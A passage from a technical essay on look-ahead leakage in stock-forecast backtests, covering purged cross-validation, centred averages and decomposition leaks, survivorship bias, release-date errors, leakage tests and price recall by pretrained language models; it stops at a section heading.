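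If the results of any two paths have a correlation of 0.9, five paths contain as much information as

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9) = 1.09

independent ones. A thousand paths with the same correlation would be worth 1.11. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) raises a similar objection to a related method, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, whose inventors did not examine closely enough how strongly its test sets are correlated.

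More paths can also mean less training data, which can make the results less convincing than the number of paths may suggest. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) divides the history into ten folds and tests on eight at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 paths. Each model has only the other two folds for training, a fifth of the history or about 3.5 years, and the researchers set aside a fifth of that for validation. Purging and the embargo take 21 days each.

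### A limit on every way of splitting

Li proved that no design can train on nearly all the data, test on nearly all of it, and avoid training on the future. With α for the smallest share of the data that any model trains on, β for the share that the tests cover, and Λ for the largest share that any model uses from the future of one of its test points,

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

A single split can train on the first 70% of a price series and test on the last 30%, so it needs no future data. Five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 80% of the series and tests on every block, so the model that forecasts the first block is trained entirely on later data. Λ, the largest share of the series that any model trains on from after the period it forecasts, is therefore at least 0.8. For the six-group combinatorial design, Λ is about two thirds before purging.

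The proof uses the earliest test day. Suppose a design tests 90 percent of 2,500 days, and every model trains on at least 60 percent. The earliest test day can be no later than day 251, because the remaining days must include all 2,250 test days. At most 250 days come before it, but its model trains on at least 1,500, so at least 1,250 training days, or 50 percent of the history, must come after the test day. This matches the inequality, since 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5. The proof depends only on the number of days, so it applies to any model and any market.

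Avoiding future data also has a drawback, because it leaves less data for training. Li shows that if a chronological design tests equal blocks that together cover the whole history, its models train on less than half the data on average. The model tested on the first block would have no training data.

The size of the training set also limits how far the future data can be from the test data. A model that trains on 1,500 of 2,500 days leaves out 1,000. Every day from its earliest test day up to the next training day must be among those 1,000, so if the model uses any data from after its earliest test day, the first of that data comes at most 1,000 days later.

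How much the future data distort the result depends on how far they are from the test day, not on how much data there is. Li imagines replacing them with an independent copy from the same process, which would contain no information about the test day. If the market's memory is short and the data are far enough away, the real data and the copy can be made to coincide almost always, so the replacement hardly changes the model's expected loss on the test day. The possible bias shrinks as the distance grows, at a rate set by the remaining dependence between the two periods.

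### The experiment on pure noise

Li illustrated this with the same 3,000 days of random returns and 20-day labels as in the walk-forward comparison, where the true correlation between forecasts and outcomes was zero. The inputs were four averages of past returns, exponentially weighted towards recent days with half-lives of 5, 10, 20 and 40 days. The model was a nearest-neighbour regression, which finds the training row with the most similar inputs and predicts that row's label. The scores are information coefficients, averaged over eight repetitions.

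| Method | Average information coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | +0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold | +0.004 | 0.012 |
| Purged 5-fold, 20-day gaps | +0.000 | 0.012 |

Shuffled and contiguous folds train on the same share of future data, up to about 80 percent of the history. The only important difference is where in the history those data fall. An information coefficient of 0.318 would correspond to an R² of about 10 percent after shrinking the forecasts, even though there was nothing to predict.

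Li then removed all training rows within a given distance of each test row:

| Days removed on each side | Information coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.340 |
| 2 | +0.134 |
| 4 | +0.071 |
| 6 | +0.040 |
| 8 | +0.023 |
| 10 | +0.012 |
| 14 | 0.000 |

The false skill disappears before the gap reaches 20 days, even though labels 15 days apart still share a quarter of their returns. Once the closest rows are removed, the row with the most similar inputs is less likely to have an overlapping label. A different model could exploit the remaining overlap better, so the experiment doesn't justify using a gap shorter than the label period.

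The result for contiguous folds is encouraging, but it comes from a simulated market that never changes. Li states that an embargo can only remove dependence that fades with time. If the relation between inputs and returns changes permanently, training on later years exposes the model to the new conditions, however wide the gap between training and test data.

### The dispute over walk-forward

López de Prado objects to walk-forward evaluation because it tests only one sequence of events and bases the early forecasts on little data. He describes a share strategy tested from January 2007 to January 2017. It learns first from a mix of rallies and falls, then from the long rally after March 2009, and ends up mostly predicting rises. Testing it on the same years in reverse would give a very different result. He also argues that if training on the past protected against optimistic results, backward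 tests would systematically look better, and he says they do not.

The comparison shows that the order of events matters, but that is not always a fault in the test. Someone forecasting in 2017 would have had the long rally in the training data. If markets change, a model that adapts will also perform differently when tested on the years in reverse order, even if it hasn't fitted noise. López de Prado gives no figures comparing forward and backward tests, so his argument is hard to assess.

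In *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (2024), Arian, Norouzi and Seco compared evaluation methods in simulated markets. They found that combinatorial purged cross-validation was better than walk-forward at avoiding overfitted strategies, which score well in a test by fitting its noise but do worse on new data.

Critics can reply that the combinatorial method trains on the future, and that simulated markets may not change the way real ones do. A simulation follows rules fixed in advance. Even if it alternates between calm and turbulent periods, later years provide more examples of the same process, so training on them clearly helps, and it lets a test cover more days with larger training sets. In a real market, a pattern may vanish for good once enough traders know about it. A model trained on the years after that will avoid a mistake that no forecaster at the time could have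 known to avoid.

*Backtesting with Historical Market Data* takes the strictest position, calling k-fold simulations of trading "very dangerous in practice" and recommending repeated walk-forward tests on random subsets instead. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) uses cross-validation but removes five days of data on each side of the test interval. The researchers note that this sometimes tests a model on data from before its training period, so for some analyses they also train on an earlier interval and test on a later one. If only the cross-validated result is good, the model may depend on information from the future, although the smaller training set in the chronological test could also explain the difference.

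### Choosing a model is not the same as estimating its error

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use tests both to estimate a model's error and to choose between models. A biased method can be good enough for choosing. Suppose three models will have RMSEs of 50, 51 and 52 points in real use, and cross-validation estimates them at 45, 46 and 47. The estimates are all 5 points too low, but the researcher still picks the best model.

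Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, studied this use separately. On 3,111 series, they had ten evaluation methods choose among 50 autoregressive models using the first 70 percent of the data. They then compared the chosen model's RMSE on the last 30 percent with that of the model that turned out best. The methods picked the best model only 7 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a random choice. The typical loss from a wrong choice was nevertheless small:

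| Method of choosing | Extra RMSE, all series | Extra RMSE, series under 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-forward in blocks | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Blocked k-fold | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Blocked k-fold with gaps | 0.30% | 1.28% |
| Shuffled k-fold | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Single split by date | 0.58% | 2.25% |

Shuffled k-fold was nearly as good as the best methods at choosing a model, even though earlier work had found it poor at estimating error. The single split by date did worst, probably because it relies on one test period. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that ignoring time order when choosing a model is generally not a problem.

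That conclusion cannot safely be applied to share forecasts. The forecasts it was based on were all for one step ahead, so no labels overlapped. When labels do overlap, the leak helps some models far more than others. A nearest-neighbour model can copy a neighbouring label almost exactly, while a no-change forecast gains nothing, so shuffled folds would wrongly favour the nearest-neighbour model. Even small losses from choosing the wrong model matter, because an R² of 0.5 percent lowers the RMSE by only 0.25 percent. A typical mistake in choosing a model could therefore raise the error by as much as a good return forecaster lowers it.

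Li advises using purged k-fold to choose among candidates, if the market seems stable enough, and a strictly later period to estimate performance. A researcher can do both in the 2,500-day example. On the evening of day 1,000, they can run purged five-fold cross-validation on rows 1 to 980. With 20-day gaps and a ten-day embargo, a candidate tested on a middle block trains on about 734 rows, slightly more than the 710 in the chronological design. The researcher can also compare the candidates on all 980 rows instead of only the last 250.

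The chosen model then trains on all 980 rows and forecasts the next block. Some candidates trained on data from after their validation days, but none used data from after day 1,000. If changes in the market led to a poor choice of model during cross-validation, the forecasts for days 1,001 to 1,250 will be less accurate.

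## How does future information enter a chronologically split test?

Splitting data by date controls which rows a model trains on and which it forecasts, but not what each row contains. If each day's inputs include a number that nobody had until two days later, the model receives future information on every day of the test, even though all its training rows are older than the test rows.

Every input must have been available at the moment of decision. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) turns this rule into a testable definition. A program is free of look-ahead if, for any time t, its decision at t stays the same no matter how we change the data that become available only after t. The definition depends on when a number became available, which can be weeks after the date it describes.

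### Smoothing and decomposition that reach forward

A trailing three-day average for Tuesday covers Sunday's, Monday's and Tuesday's values, or the last three trading days for a share. A centred average covers Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Centred averages look better on a chart because they don't lag behind the series, but they are disastrous as inputs to a forecast. With s for the average,

s(t) = [p(t−1) + p(t) + p(t+1)] / 3

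which anyone can rearrange to

p(t+1) = 3s(t) − p(t) − p(t−1)

Suppose a share closes at $100 on Monday, $103 on Tuesday and $101 on Wednesday. The centred average for Tuesday is $101.33, and 3 × 101.33 − 103 − 100 gives Wednesday's $101. A linear regression that receives the average and the last two prices can learn this formula from the training data. It will then forecast every close in the test period almost exactly, wherever the researcher splits the history.

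Decomposition can leak future information in the same way. Researchers use it to separate a price series into components, from fast fluctuations to a slow trend, that they hope will be easier to forecast. Common methods include wavelet transforms and empirical mode decomposition, which draws curves through the peaks and troughs of a series and subtracts the line midway between them. Tuesday's price is a peak only if Wednesday's is lower, so the components for Tuesday depend on Wednesday's price. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) lists many studies from various fields that decompose a whole series before dividing it into training and test data. It also cites earlier work showing that each new data point significantly alters the components already calculated.

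The fastest component is the most dangerous. In the three-day example, it is the part of the price that the average leaves out. If e(t) is the price change from day t−1 to day t, then

p(t) − s(t) = [e(t) − e(t+1)] / 3

Today's change is known, so this component reveals tomorrow's.

Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, measured the leak on six natural series, including wave height, wind speed and temperature. They gave an LSTM each series together with its components. The input window always stopped before the value being forecast, so any leak had to come from how they calculated the components. When they decomposed the whole series at once, errors fell by up to 91.4 percent. When they recalculated the components at every step from past data, the LSTM did slightly worse than it did without components. When they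 added the components one at a time, the fastest-varying one produced most of the false gain.

The effect is smaller for share indices, but still large. Furlaneto (2017), in *An analysis of Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition applied to Trend Prediction*, forecast whether each of eight indices would rise or fall the next day, over 200 test days. The table gives the results for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates rises from falls with a flat boundary. The last column shows the final value of 100 units of money traded on its S&P 500 forecasts, ignoring trading costs.

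| Inputs | Accuracy, S&P 500 | Average accuracy, eight indices | Final value of 100, S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only | 54.5% | 63.4% | 108.9 |
| Components from past data | 60.0% | 61.2% | 120.1 |
| Components from the whole series | 72.5% | 69.2% | 319.6 |

Holding the index would have turned 100 into 103. Furlaneto tried many combinations of inputs and reported the best accuracy and final value for each index on the test days, so all three rows overstate performance. An accuracy measured over 200 days also has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the S&P 500 gain from past-only components could be chance, and the average over eight indices shows no gain. The jump to 72.5 percent is much harder to explain by chance. For the exchange rate between the dollar and the Brazilian real, whole-series components turned 100 into 2,181, compared with 151 for past-only components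 and 189 for holding. In the journal version, *Bias effect on predicting market trends with EMD* (2017), Carnelossi Furlaneto, Oliveira and colleagues concluded that the decomposition gave no general advantage once they had removed the look-ahead.

Researchers still build forecasters that use decomposition. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *A decomposition-integration framework coupling singular spectrum analysis with a volatility-adaptive LSTM*, report errors 60 to 70 percent below those of a standard LSTM on five American and Chinese price series. If their standard LSTM were about as accurate as the no-change forecast, as Sitaula and Opitz's LSTMs were, an RMSE 60 percent lower would mean an out-of-sample R² of 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent, when the usual figure is a fraction of a percent. That gap suggests either that the standard LSTM was unusually poor or that the components contain information from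 later prices. The abstract doesn't specify whether "the original series" that was decomposed includes the test days, so the gain is hard to trust until that is known.

Decomposing each input window separately fixes this. *VMDNet* (2025), which forecasts electricity demand, does so with windows that end at the forecast origin. Splitting the data first and then decomposing each period is not always enough. *Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting for Mountainous Wind Farms* decomposes its training, validation and test blocks independently, which stops information from passing between them. But if a researcher decomposes a whole test block at once, the components for its first day still depend on data from its last day.

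A correct decomposition is also less useful for forecasting because the method has no prices after the end of the window. The component values nearest the end, which matter most for the forecast, are therefore the least reliable.

### Windows cut before the split

An LSTM usually receives its data as short windows, for example ten days of values followed by the value to forecast. Many programmers cut the whole history into windows and then split the windows into training and test sets. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, compared this with splitting the history first and then cutting each part into windows. They used 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017, not share prices, and repeated each experiment ten times.

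With a single split into 80 percent training and 20 percent test data, the effect of cutting windows before splitting the data ranged from a 2.5 percent increase in RMSE to a 2.6 percent reduction. With a separate validation period, cutting windows first lowered the RMSE by 1.6 to 5.0 percent. In ten-fold cross-validation, it lowered the RMSE by 3.7 to 20.5 percent, with the largest reduction for forecasts three steps ahead.

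Small effects are to be expected with a chronological split. The first test window contains the last few training days, but this is not a leak, because a forecaster would already have known those values. Cutting the windows after the split discards legitimate forecasts for about the first ten of the 292 test days when windows are ten days long. Scoring slightly different days may account for some of the differences of 2 or 3 percent.

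In cross-validation, test data does leak into training, because the first training windows after the test block include test outcomes among their inputs. The 20.5 percent result seems reliable, since the two average RMSEs, 2.30 and 2.89, differ by far more than variation between repeated runs would explain. The 19.3 percent result for forecasts two steps ahead is less certain, because the RMSE of the clean runs had a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.01 for the leaky runs, and a few bad runs may have widened the gap.

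For one-day share forecasts in date order, then, cutting windows first is mostly harmless, although shuffling them before the split is not.

### One rule changed at a time

*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several forms of look-ahead leakage within one trading simulation. It uses daily data from 2010 to 2024 on 439 large American companies from the S&P 500 and 186 large Chinese companies from the CSI 300, with a walk-forward test for each year from 2016 to 2024.

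They tested six kinds of forecaster. The simplest is a momentum rule that ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days. Ridge regression is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and LightGBM combines many small decision trees. The other three are an LSTM, a transformer and a graph network, which also receives data on companies whose shares tend to move together. For each day, they simulated buying equal amounts of the 10 percent of shares with the highest scores, with a fee of 0.05 percent of the amount traded.

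In the clean version, the inputs stop at the close of day t and the purchase takes place at the open of day t+1. Zhang and colleagues then broke one rule at a time and left everything else unchanged:

- Centred features: rolling averages and similar statistics extend three days beyond day t.
- Same-day open: the inputs include day t's high, low, close and volume, but the purchase takes place at that day's open.
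- Whole-sample scaling: the averages and standard deviations used to scale the inputs come from the full history instead of the training data.
- Future graph: the correlations that link companies come from about six months on each side of the start of the month, instead of the year before it.
- Same-day close: the purchase takes place at the close of day t, a price that the inputs already contain.

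The table gives the clean Sharpe ratio for a forecast horizon of five days, then the amount that each breach added to it.

| Market and model | Clean | Centred features | Same-day open | Whole-sample scaling | Future graph | Same-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, momentum | 0.49 | 0.00 | 5.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| US, ridge | 0.68 | 19.43 | 21.65 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| US, LightGBM | 0.57 | 20.11 | 22.83 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
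| US, graph network | 0.33 | 18.83 | 21.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| US, LSTM | 0.25 | 4.67 | 4.26 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| US, transformer | −0.20 | 9.19 | 6.09 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| China, momentum | 0.44 | 0.00 | 6.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| China, ridge | 0.84 | 21.70 | 26.16 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| China, LightGBM | 0.93 | 21.78 | 26.04 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| China, graph network | 0.62 | 20.89 | 23.82 | −0.02 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
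| China, LSTM | 0.43 | 10.31 | 7.64 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| China, transformer | −0.01 | 12.40 | 10.79 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

With centred features, ridge regression on American shares has a Sharpe ratio of 20.11, compared with 0.68 in the clean version. Dividing 20.11 by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an average daily return of 1.27 standard deviations. If returns are normally distributed, the portfolio loses money on 10 percent of days, compared with 48 percent in the clean version.

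Centred features raised the Sharpe ratio of every trained model in all nine test years. Same-day-open trading did the same, except in one year for the LSTM on American shares at the five-day horizon. High trading costs did not expose the leaks. When Zhang and colleagues raised the cost to 0.5 percent, the clean ridge portfolio's Sharpe ratio on American shares fell to −2.43, but it stayed above 14 with either of the two large leaks.

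Forecasting 20 days ahead instead of five barely reduced the effect of the leak. Centred features still added 17.43 to the Sharpe ratio of ridge regression on American shares, even though three leaked days are a small part of a 20-day return. This is because the simulation ranks the shares again every day and earns one day's return at a time, which lies entirely within the leaked period.

### Why some breaches matter and others hardly do

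The size of the gain depends mainly on whether the forbidden data contain the return the portfolio is about to earn. A purchase at Tuesday's open earns the move from Tuesday's open to Wednesday's open. Tuesday's close reveals most of that move, so even a crude rule is profitable. Momentum ranks shares by their 20-day return, and Tuesday is only one of those days. If daily returns are independent and equally volatile, the correlation between a 20-day return and its last day is 1/√20, or 0.22. Part of Tuesday's return happened overnight, before the purchase, so the useful correlation is somewhat lower. It is still several times the 0.05 or so that a genuine forecaster might hope for, and it added 5.41 to the Sharpe ratio. Centred features did not change momentum's results because momentum does not use them.

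Assuming a purchase at the close adds little for the opposite reason. The inputs stop at the close and the return starts there, so they don't overlap. The assumption is still unrealistic, since a trader would need to know the closing price before placing an order filled at that price.

Whole-sample scaling subtracted one number from an input and divided the result by another, using the same two numbers for every company, so it did not change how the companies ranked on a given day. Decision trees depend only on the order of the values, and a linear regression can adjust its coefficients to undo the scaling. In ridge regression the scaling slightly alters the effect of the penalty, but the penalty hardly matters with hundreds of thousands of training rows. The future graph shows which companies will move together, but not whether they will rise or fall.

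The LSTM and the transformer gained less from the two large leaks, but this may be because they were trained so little, not because they are less vulnerable to leakage. Each made only one pass through at most 12,000 training samples, about as many rows as the American companies supply in 27 days. This may also explain why the transformer's small gains vary so much between markets.

Whole-sample scaling had a weak effect in this experiment, but it can have a stronger one elsewhere. Suppose a researcher divides each company's share price by its average over the whole history. Two shares both cost $50 in 2016. One averages $100 over the full period because it later rises, and the other averages $40 because it later falls. Their scaled prices in 2016 are 0.5 and 1.25, so a model that buys the share with the lowest scaled price picks the one that later rises. The future leaks in because each company's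 price is divided by a different number, which depends on its later prices.

Assuming that shares are bought at the closing price can also distort a test's results, particularly for small companies. Suppose buyers offer $9.95 for a share and sellers ask $10.05. If the day's last trade is a sale at $9.95, the share appears to have fallen. A rule that buys falling shares at the close earns 0.5 percent on paper when the recorded price returns to $10.00, but a real buyer would have paid $10.05.

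Matching markets by date can also let in future information. Tokyo's stock market closes hours before New York's opens, so the American return dated Monday is not available at Monday's Tokyo close. This probably helps explain why Furlaneto's linear classifier was right about Japan's Nikkei index on 71.5 percent of days from plain returns. The other indices' latest returns are a legitimate input for a forecast made after New York closes. But Furlaneto calculated profits from one Tokyo close to the next, as if a trader could act on the American returns before they were known.

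### Companies chosen with hindsight

The choice of companies can contain future information even if every price has the right date. A common shortcut is to download today's members of an index and test a model on their past prices. A company that joined the index in 2020 had usually grown beforehand, so a test that starts in 2016 and includes it gives the model a share chosen partly for its later rise. The test also omits companies that have since failed, shrunk or been taken over. The resulting error is called survivorship bias.

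It does more than raise average returns, because it can create a pattern that looks predictable. Suppose ten shares each fall from $50 to $10. Over the next year, five companies go bankrupt and their shares become worthless, while the other five recover to $20. The average return after the fall is

[5 × (−100%) + 5 × 100%] / 10 = 0

Suppose the average return after a crash is +100 percent in a database that includes only surviving companies. A model trained on that database learns to buy after a crash, and this strategy also appears to work in a chronological test because the bankrupt companies are missing from the test period too. Comparing the model with an equal investment in all the surviving shares would remove the effect of the general rise in their prices, but not this false pattern.

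A researcher needs the list of members as it stood on each past date, including companies that later disappeared. Data stored this way are called point-in-time data. The researcher also needs the final returns of the companies that disappeared. If a data provider last records a share at $2 when it leaves the exchange, and its owners eventually receive nothing, the data omit a loss of 100 percent.

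Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not fully maintain such a list. At least 422 of their 439 American companies have data for every day from 2010 to 2024, so nearly all must have survived the whole period. The clean Sharpe ratios may therefore be too high. The estimates of how much each breach adds are more reliable, because both runs in every comparison use the same companies. Forecasting the level of an index avoids most of the problem, since the level published on each date reflects the index's members at the time.

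### Accounts and prices that changed later

Company accounts have two dates, the end of the period they cover and the day the company published them. Suppose a company announces on 20 February that it earned $1.00 a share in the quarter ending 31 December. In August it corrects the figure to $0.60, and its share price falls. Many databases would store only the $0.60, dated 31 December. A test that uses this figure to make a forecast on 15 January relies on a result the company had not yet announced and a correction it would not make for another seven months. A model that sells shares in companies with low earnings then appears to have predicted the August price fall.

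Adjusted prices cause a less obvious problem. When a company splits each share into ten, its price drops by 90 percent although the owners have lost nothing. Data providers therefore divide all earlier prices by ten. They make a similar correction for dividends. After a $1 dividend on a $100 share, for example, they multiply earlier prices by 0.99. The adjusted price is

a(t) = p(t) · k(t)

where k(t) is the product of the correction factors for all splits and dividends after day t. When a researcher calculates a return from two adjusted prices, the factors for events after both dates cancel, so later corrections do not affect it.

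The level of an adjusted price, however, depends on the future. Suppose two companies' shares each cost $100 in 2010. The first company's share price rises twentyfold, and the company then splits each share into 20. The second company's share price stays at $100. In today's adjusted data, their 2010 prices are $5 and $100. In the test, a rule that buys shares below $10 would buy the first company's shares, but in 2010 it would have bought neither. A model that compares companies should therefore use returns or ratios, or prices adjusted only for events up to the forecast origin.

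### Unemployment figures before their release

Statistical agencies publish economic data late and revise it afterwards. A country's unemployment rate for April, for example, is published in May. To combine this monthly figure with daily prices, researchers repeat it on every day until the next figure begins, which they call forward-filling. If they start before the publication date, the model receives the figure before it was public.

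Suppose unemployment is 4 percent in February and March, 14 percent in April and 13 percent in May, roughly as in the United States in 2020. The statistics office publishes March's rate on 3 April, April's on 8 May and May's on 5 June. Many databases store April's rate under the date 1 April, so filling forward from that date gives the wrong values:

| Forecast origin | Value filled by the month it describes | Latest published value |
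|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 14% (April) | 4% (February) |
| 15 April | 14% (April) | 4% (March) |
| 7 May | 13% (May) | 4% (March) |
| 8 May | 13% (May) | 14% (April) |

On 1 April the model receives April's rate, which will not be public for another 37 days. Delaying the whole series by one month, a common fix, is not enough because April's rate would still enter the data on 1 May, a week before its release. Each value should enter the data on its publication date, or on the next day if the forecast uses prices from before the announcement.

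Revisions can also let future information into a test. If the office later changes April's figure from 14 percent to 14.2, a test should use 14 until the date of the change. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive called ALFRED that stores successive versions of many American series for this purpose.

Sitaula and Opitz may have made the release-date mistake in their S&P 500 study. Their inputs include the monthly unemployment rate and a monthly survey of consumer sentiment, and they say they "forward-fill values within their reporting period". Read literally, this means that April's rate fills the days of April. They also say that every input was available by the end of the day on which the forecast was made. That would require shifting the monthly series to their release dates. They describe no such shift, but their code would show whether they made one.

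If the flaw is there, it gave extra information to the regressions and neural networks but not to the no-change forecast. The models were still less accurate than the no-change forecast, so the flaw gives no reason to doubt that result. The extra information probably made little difference, because the 966 test days contain only about 46 monthly values, and a model cannot use an unemployment rate that stays the same for a month to distinguish a day when the market rises from the next day when it falls.

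### Tests that detect leakage

In the most direct test for look-ahead, the researcher calculates and saves all inputs and forecasts up to a chosen date, replaces all later data with random numbers, and reruns the program with the same random seed. If any input or forecast up to that date differs from its saved value, the program has used future data.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on ridge regression in 2024. When they altered future data, the clean version's scores did not change, but the scores of the version with centred features moved by 3.06 on the American data and 2.41 on the Chinese data, in normalised units. To test trading at the open, they replaced the same day's high, low, close and volume with values that a trader could have known at the open. The Sharpe ratio of the same-day-open version fell by 35.35 in the United States and 20.43 in China, while the clean version changed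 only slightly.

Checking one date can miss look-ahead leakage, because some steps run only once a month or when the model is refitted. Even checking many dates cannot prove that a program is free of leakage. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program in an unrestricted programming language, whether it uses future information. The paper also presents a restricted language in which a checker can guarantee that the programs it accepts are free of leakage.

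The test also depends on correct availability dates. If the database stores April's unemployment rate under 1 April, before it was published, changing all data dated after 15 April leaves the rate untouched and the test misses the leak. The test cannot detect what a model learned about the period during pretraining, either.

A quicker check is to delay all inputs by one day and see how far the results fall. If a model uses the day's close to buy at the same day's open, this delay removes the leak completely, because the model then uses the previous day's close. Zhang and colleagues' centred features would still leak after a one-day delay, because they use data from up to three days ahead. Trying delays of up to a week and looking for a sudden drop in the results can also reveal leaks like this.

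A genuine signal can also weaken when the data are delayed by a day, so a drop in performance does not prove leakage. In a simple linear model where each day's return depends only on the previous day's, with a correlation of 0.06, the correlation two days apart is 0.06², or 0.0036. A one-day delay would therefore remove nearly all of the signal. But a model based on inputs that change slowly, such as company accounts, should lose very little, and if its results collapse, the researcher should check the dates for errors. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, suggests a related check, imposing strict time limits on the data to see whether performance deteriorates.

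The most complete check is to run the whole pipeline, including the scaling, decomposition, model selection and trading rules, on simulated random walks. The forecasts should then have an average correlation of zero with the returns. Over 1,000 independent test days, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.032, which is too large to reveal a small leak. Averaging over 100 simulated histories reduces it to 0.0032, which is small enough to detect a false correlation of 0.01. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that outsiders can seldom verify a forecasting program, because walk-forward evaluation constantly moves data from the test set to the training set. Simulated data help because a researcher can run them through the software without access to its code.

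The simulation has to resemble the real data closely enough for a leak to appear. To check for leaks from trading at the open, the researcher must take each day's open, high, low and close from the same simulated path. To check for survivorship bias, the researcher can simulate several hundred companies and delete those whose prices fall below some level, to mimic a database that omits failed companies. If the model then appears to predict recoveries after large falls, the researcher will need a full list of failed companies before trusting the model's results on real shares.

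## What if the model was pretrained on the test period?

A forecasting program can pass every leakage check on its data and still use future information if it contains a pretrained model. Suppose a researcher tests a language model on correctly timestamped headlines from 2020, without training it further. But the model's developer trained it on text up to the end of 2023, including articles about how the shares moved after those headlines. Splitting the researcher's own data by date doesn't remove those articles from the model's training data.

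In the notation g(X(t), θ), pretraining on the test period puts future information in the parameters θ, even if the information set X(t) contains none. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this parametric leakage, as opposed to feature leakage, where the inputs contain the future information.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might rate its tone as optimistic, while a model also trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might rate it as negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. That knowledge wouldn't change a company name or revenue figure copied from a document, but it could change a judgment of sentiment, a selection of the important risks or a forecast.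 Those last three tasks are therefore unsafe on dates before the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

### Recalling the outcome and knowing how the company fared

Pretraining on the test period can give a model precise or vague hindsight. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of a headline announcing that Google will publish its third-quarter 2019 earnings the next day. The headline is neutral, but a model that has learned that those earnings were poor may call it bad news, while one that has learned only that Google generally did well in 2019 may call it good news.

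A model that precisely recalls what happened in the test period should look better in a backtest. Its general knowledge about a company could help or hurt the results, an influence Glasserman and Lin call the distraction effect. Because that knowledge includes the company's past, it can also affect forecasts made after the training cutoff.

To measure the two together, they had GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, classify headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They then repeated this with the names of the company and its main products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They used one set of 129,431 headlines from the web and another of 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about S&P 500 companies. For each version, they simulated buying shares with good news and betting against shares with bad news for one day, without trading costs. The table gives the average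 daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

| Headlines and period | Original | Names removed | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Web, October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters, October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

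Removing the names raised returns in the training period, whereas it would have lowered them if recall had dominated. Glasserman and Lin therefore conclude that distraction hurt returns more than recall helped. For example, when Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated the news as bad for Allergan, but Allergan's shares rose 6 percent. With Allergan's name removed, the model rated the news as good. The deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15 percent. The model may have learned of this failure in training, which didn't help with a one-day forecast.

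The experiment measures only the combined effect, so it can't rule out recall. The drop in returns after September 2021 also doesn't prove that recall had inflated the earlier returns. The largest drop, from 31.0 to 11.1 basis points, was for headlines without names, and the later period has only 314 trading days.

### How much models remember

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested recall directly by asking GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, for the closing value of the S&P 500 on each trading day since 1990. One version of the question included no prices, and another included the previous two closes.

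| Question | Average error before cutoff | Average error after cutoff | Direction right before cutoff | Direction right after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices supplied | 0.61% | 16.87% | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Previous two closes supplied | 0.50% | 0.64% | 80.8% | 54.4% |

Without any prices, GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.61 percent over 33 years, which is impossible without stored information about those years. The second row shows how easy it is to miss this recall in a price forecast. When the model is given yesterday's close, its average error is small both before and after the cutoff, and only the share of correct directions reveals the recall.

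A model can recall some stocks' prices much more accurately than others. When GPT-4o was asked for month-end share prices with no context, its average error was 0.37 percent for Meta but 36 percent for Apple, which has a much longer price history. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied Apple's previous two month-end prices, the error fell to 5.9 percent. Repeating the last price would account for much of that improvement, but GPT-4o also got the direction of the price change right more often, 84 percent of the time instead of 73. More context can evidently bring out information that a bare question misses, so one failed question is weak evidence that the model doesn't remember the prices.

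A newer model shows the same pattern. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, again without supplying data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, more than ten times what a good forecaster of daily returns might achieve. For periods after the model's cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.55.

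### A test of whether recall reaches the forecast

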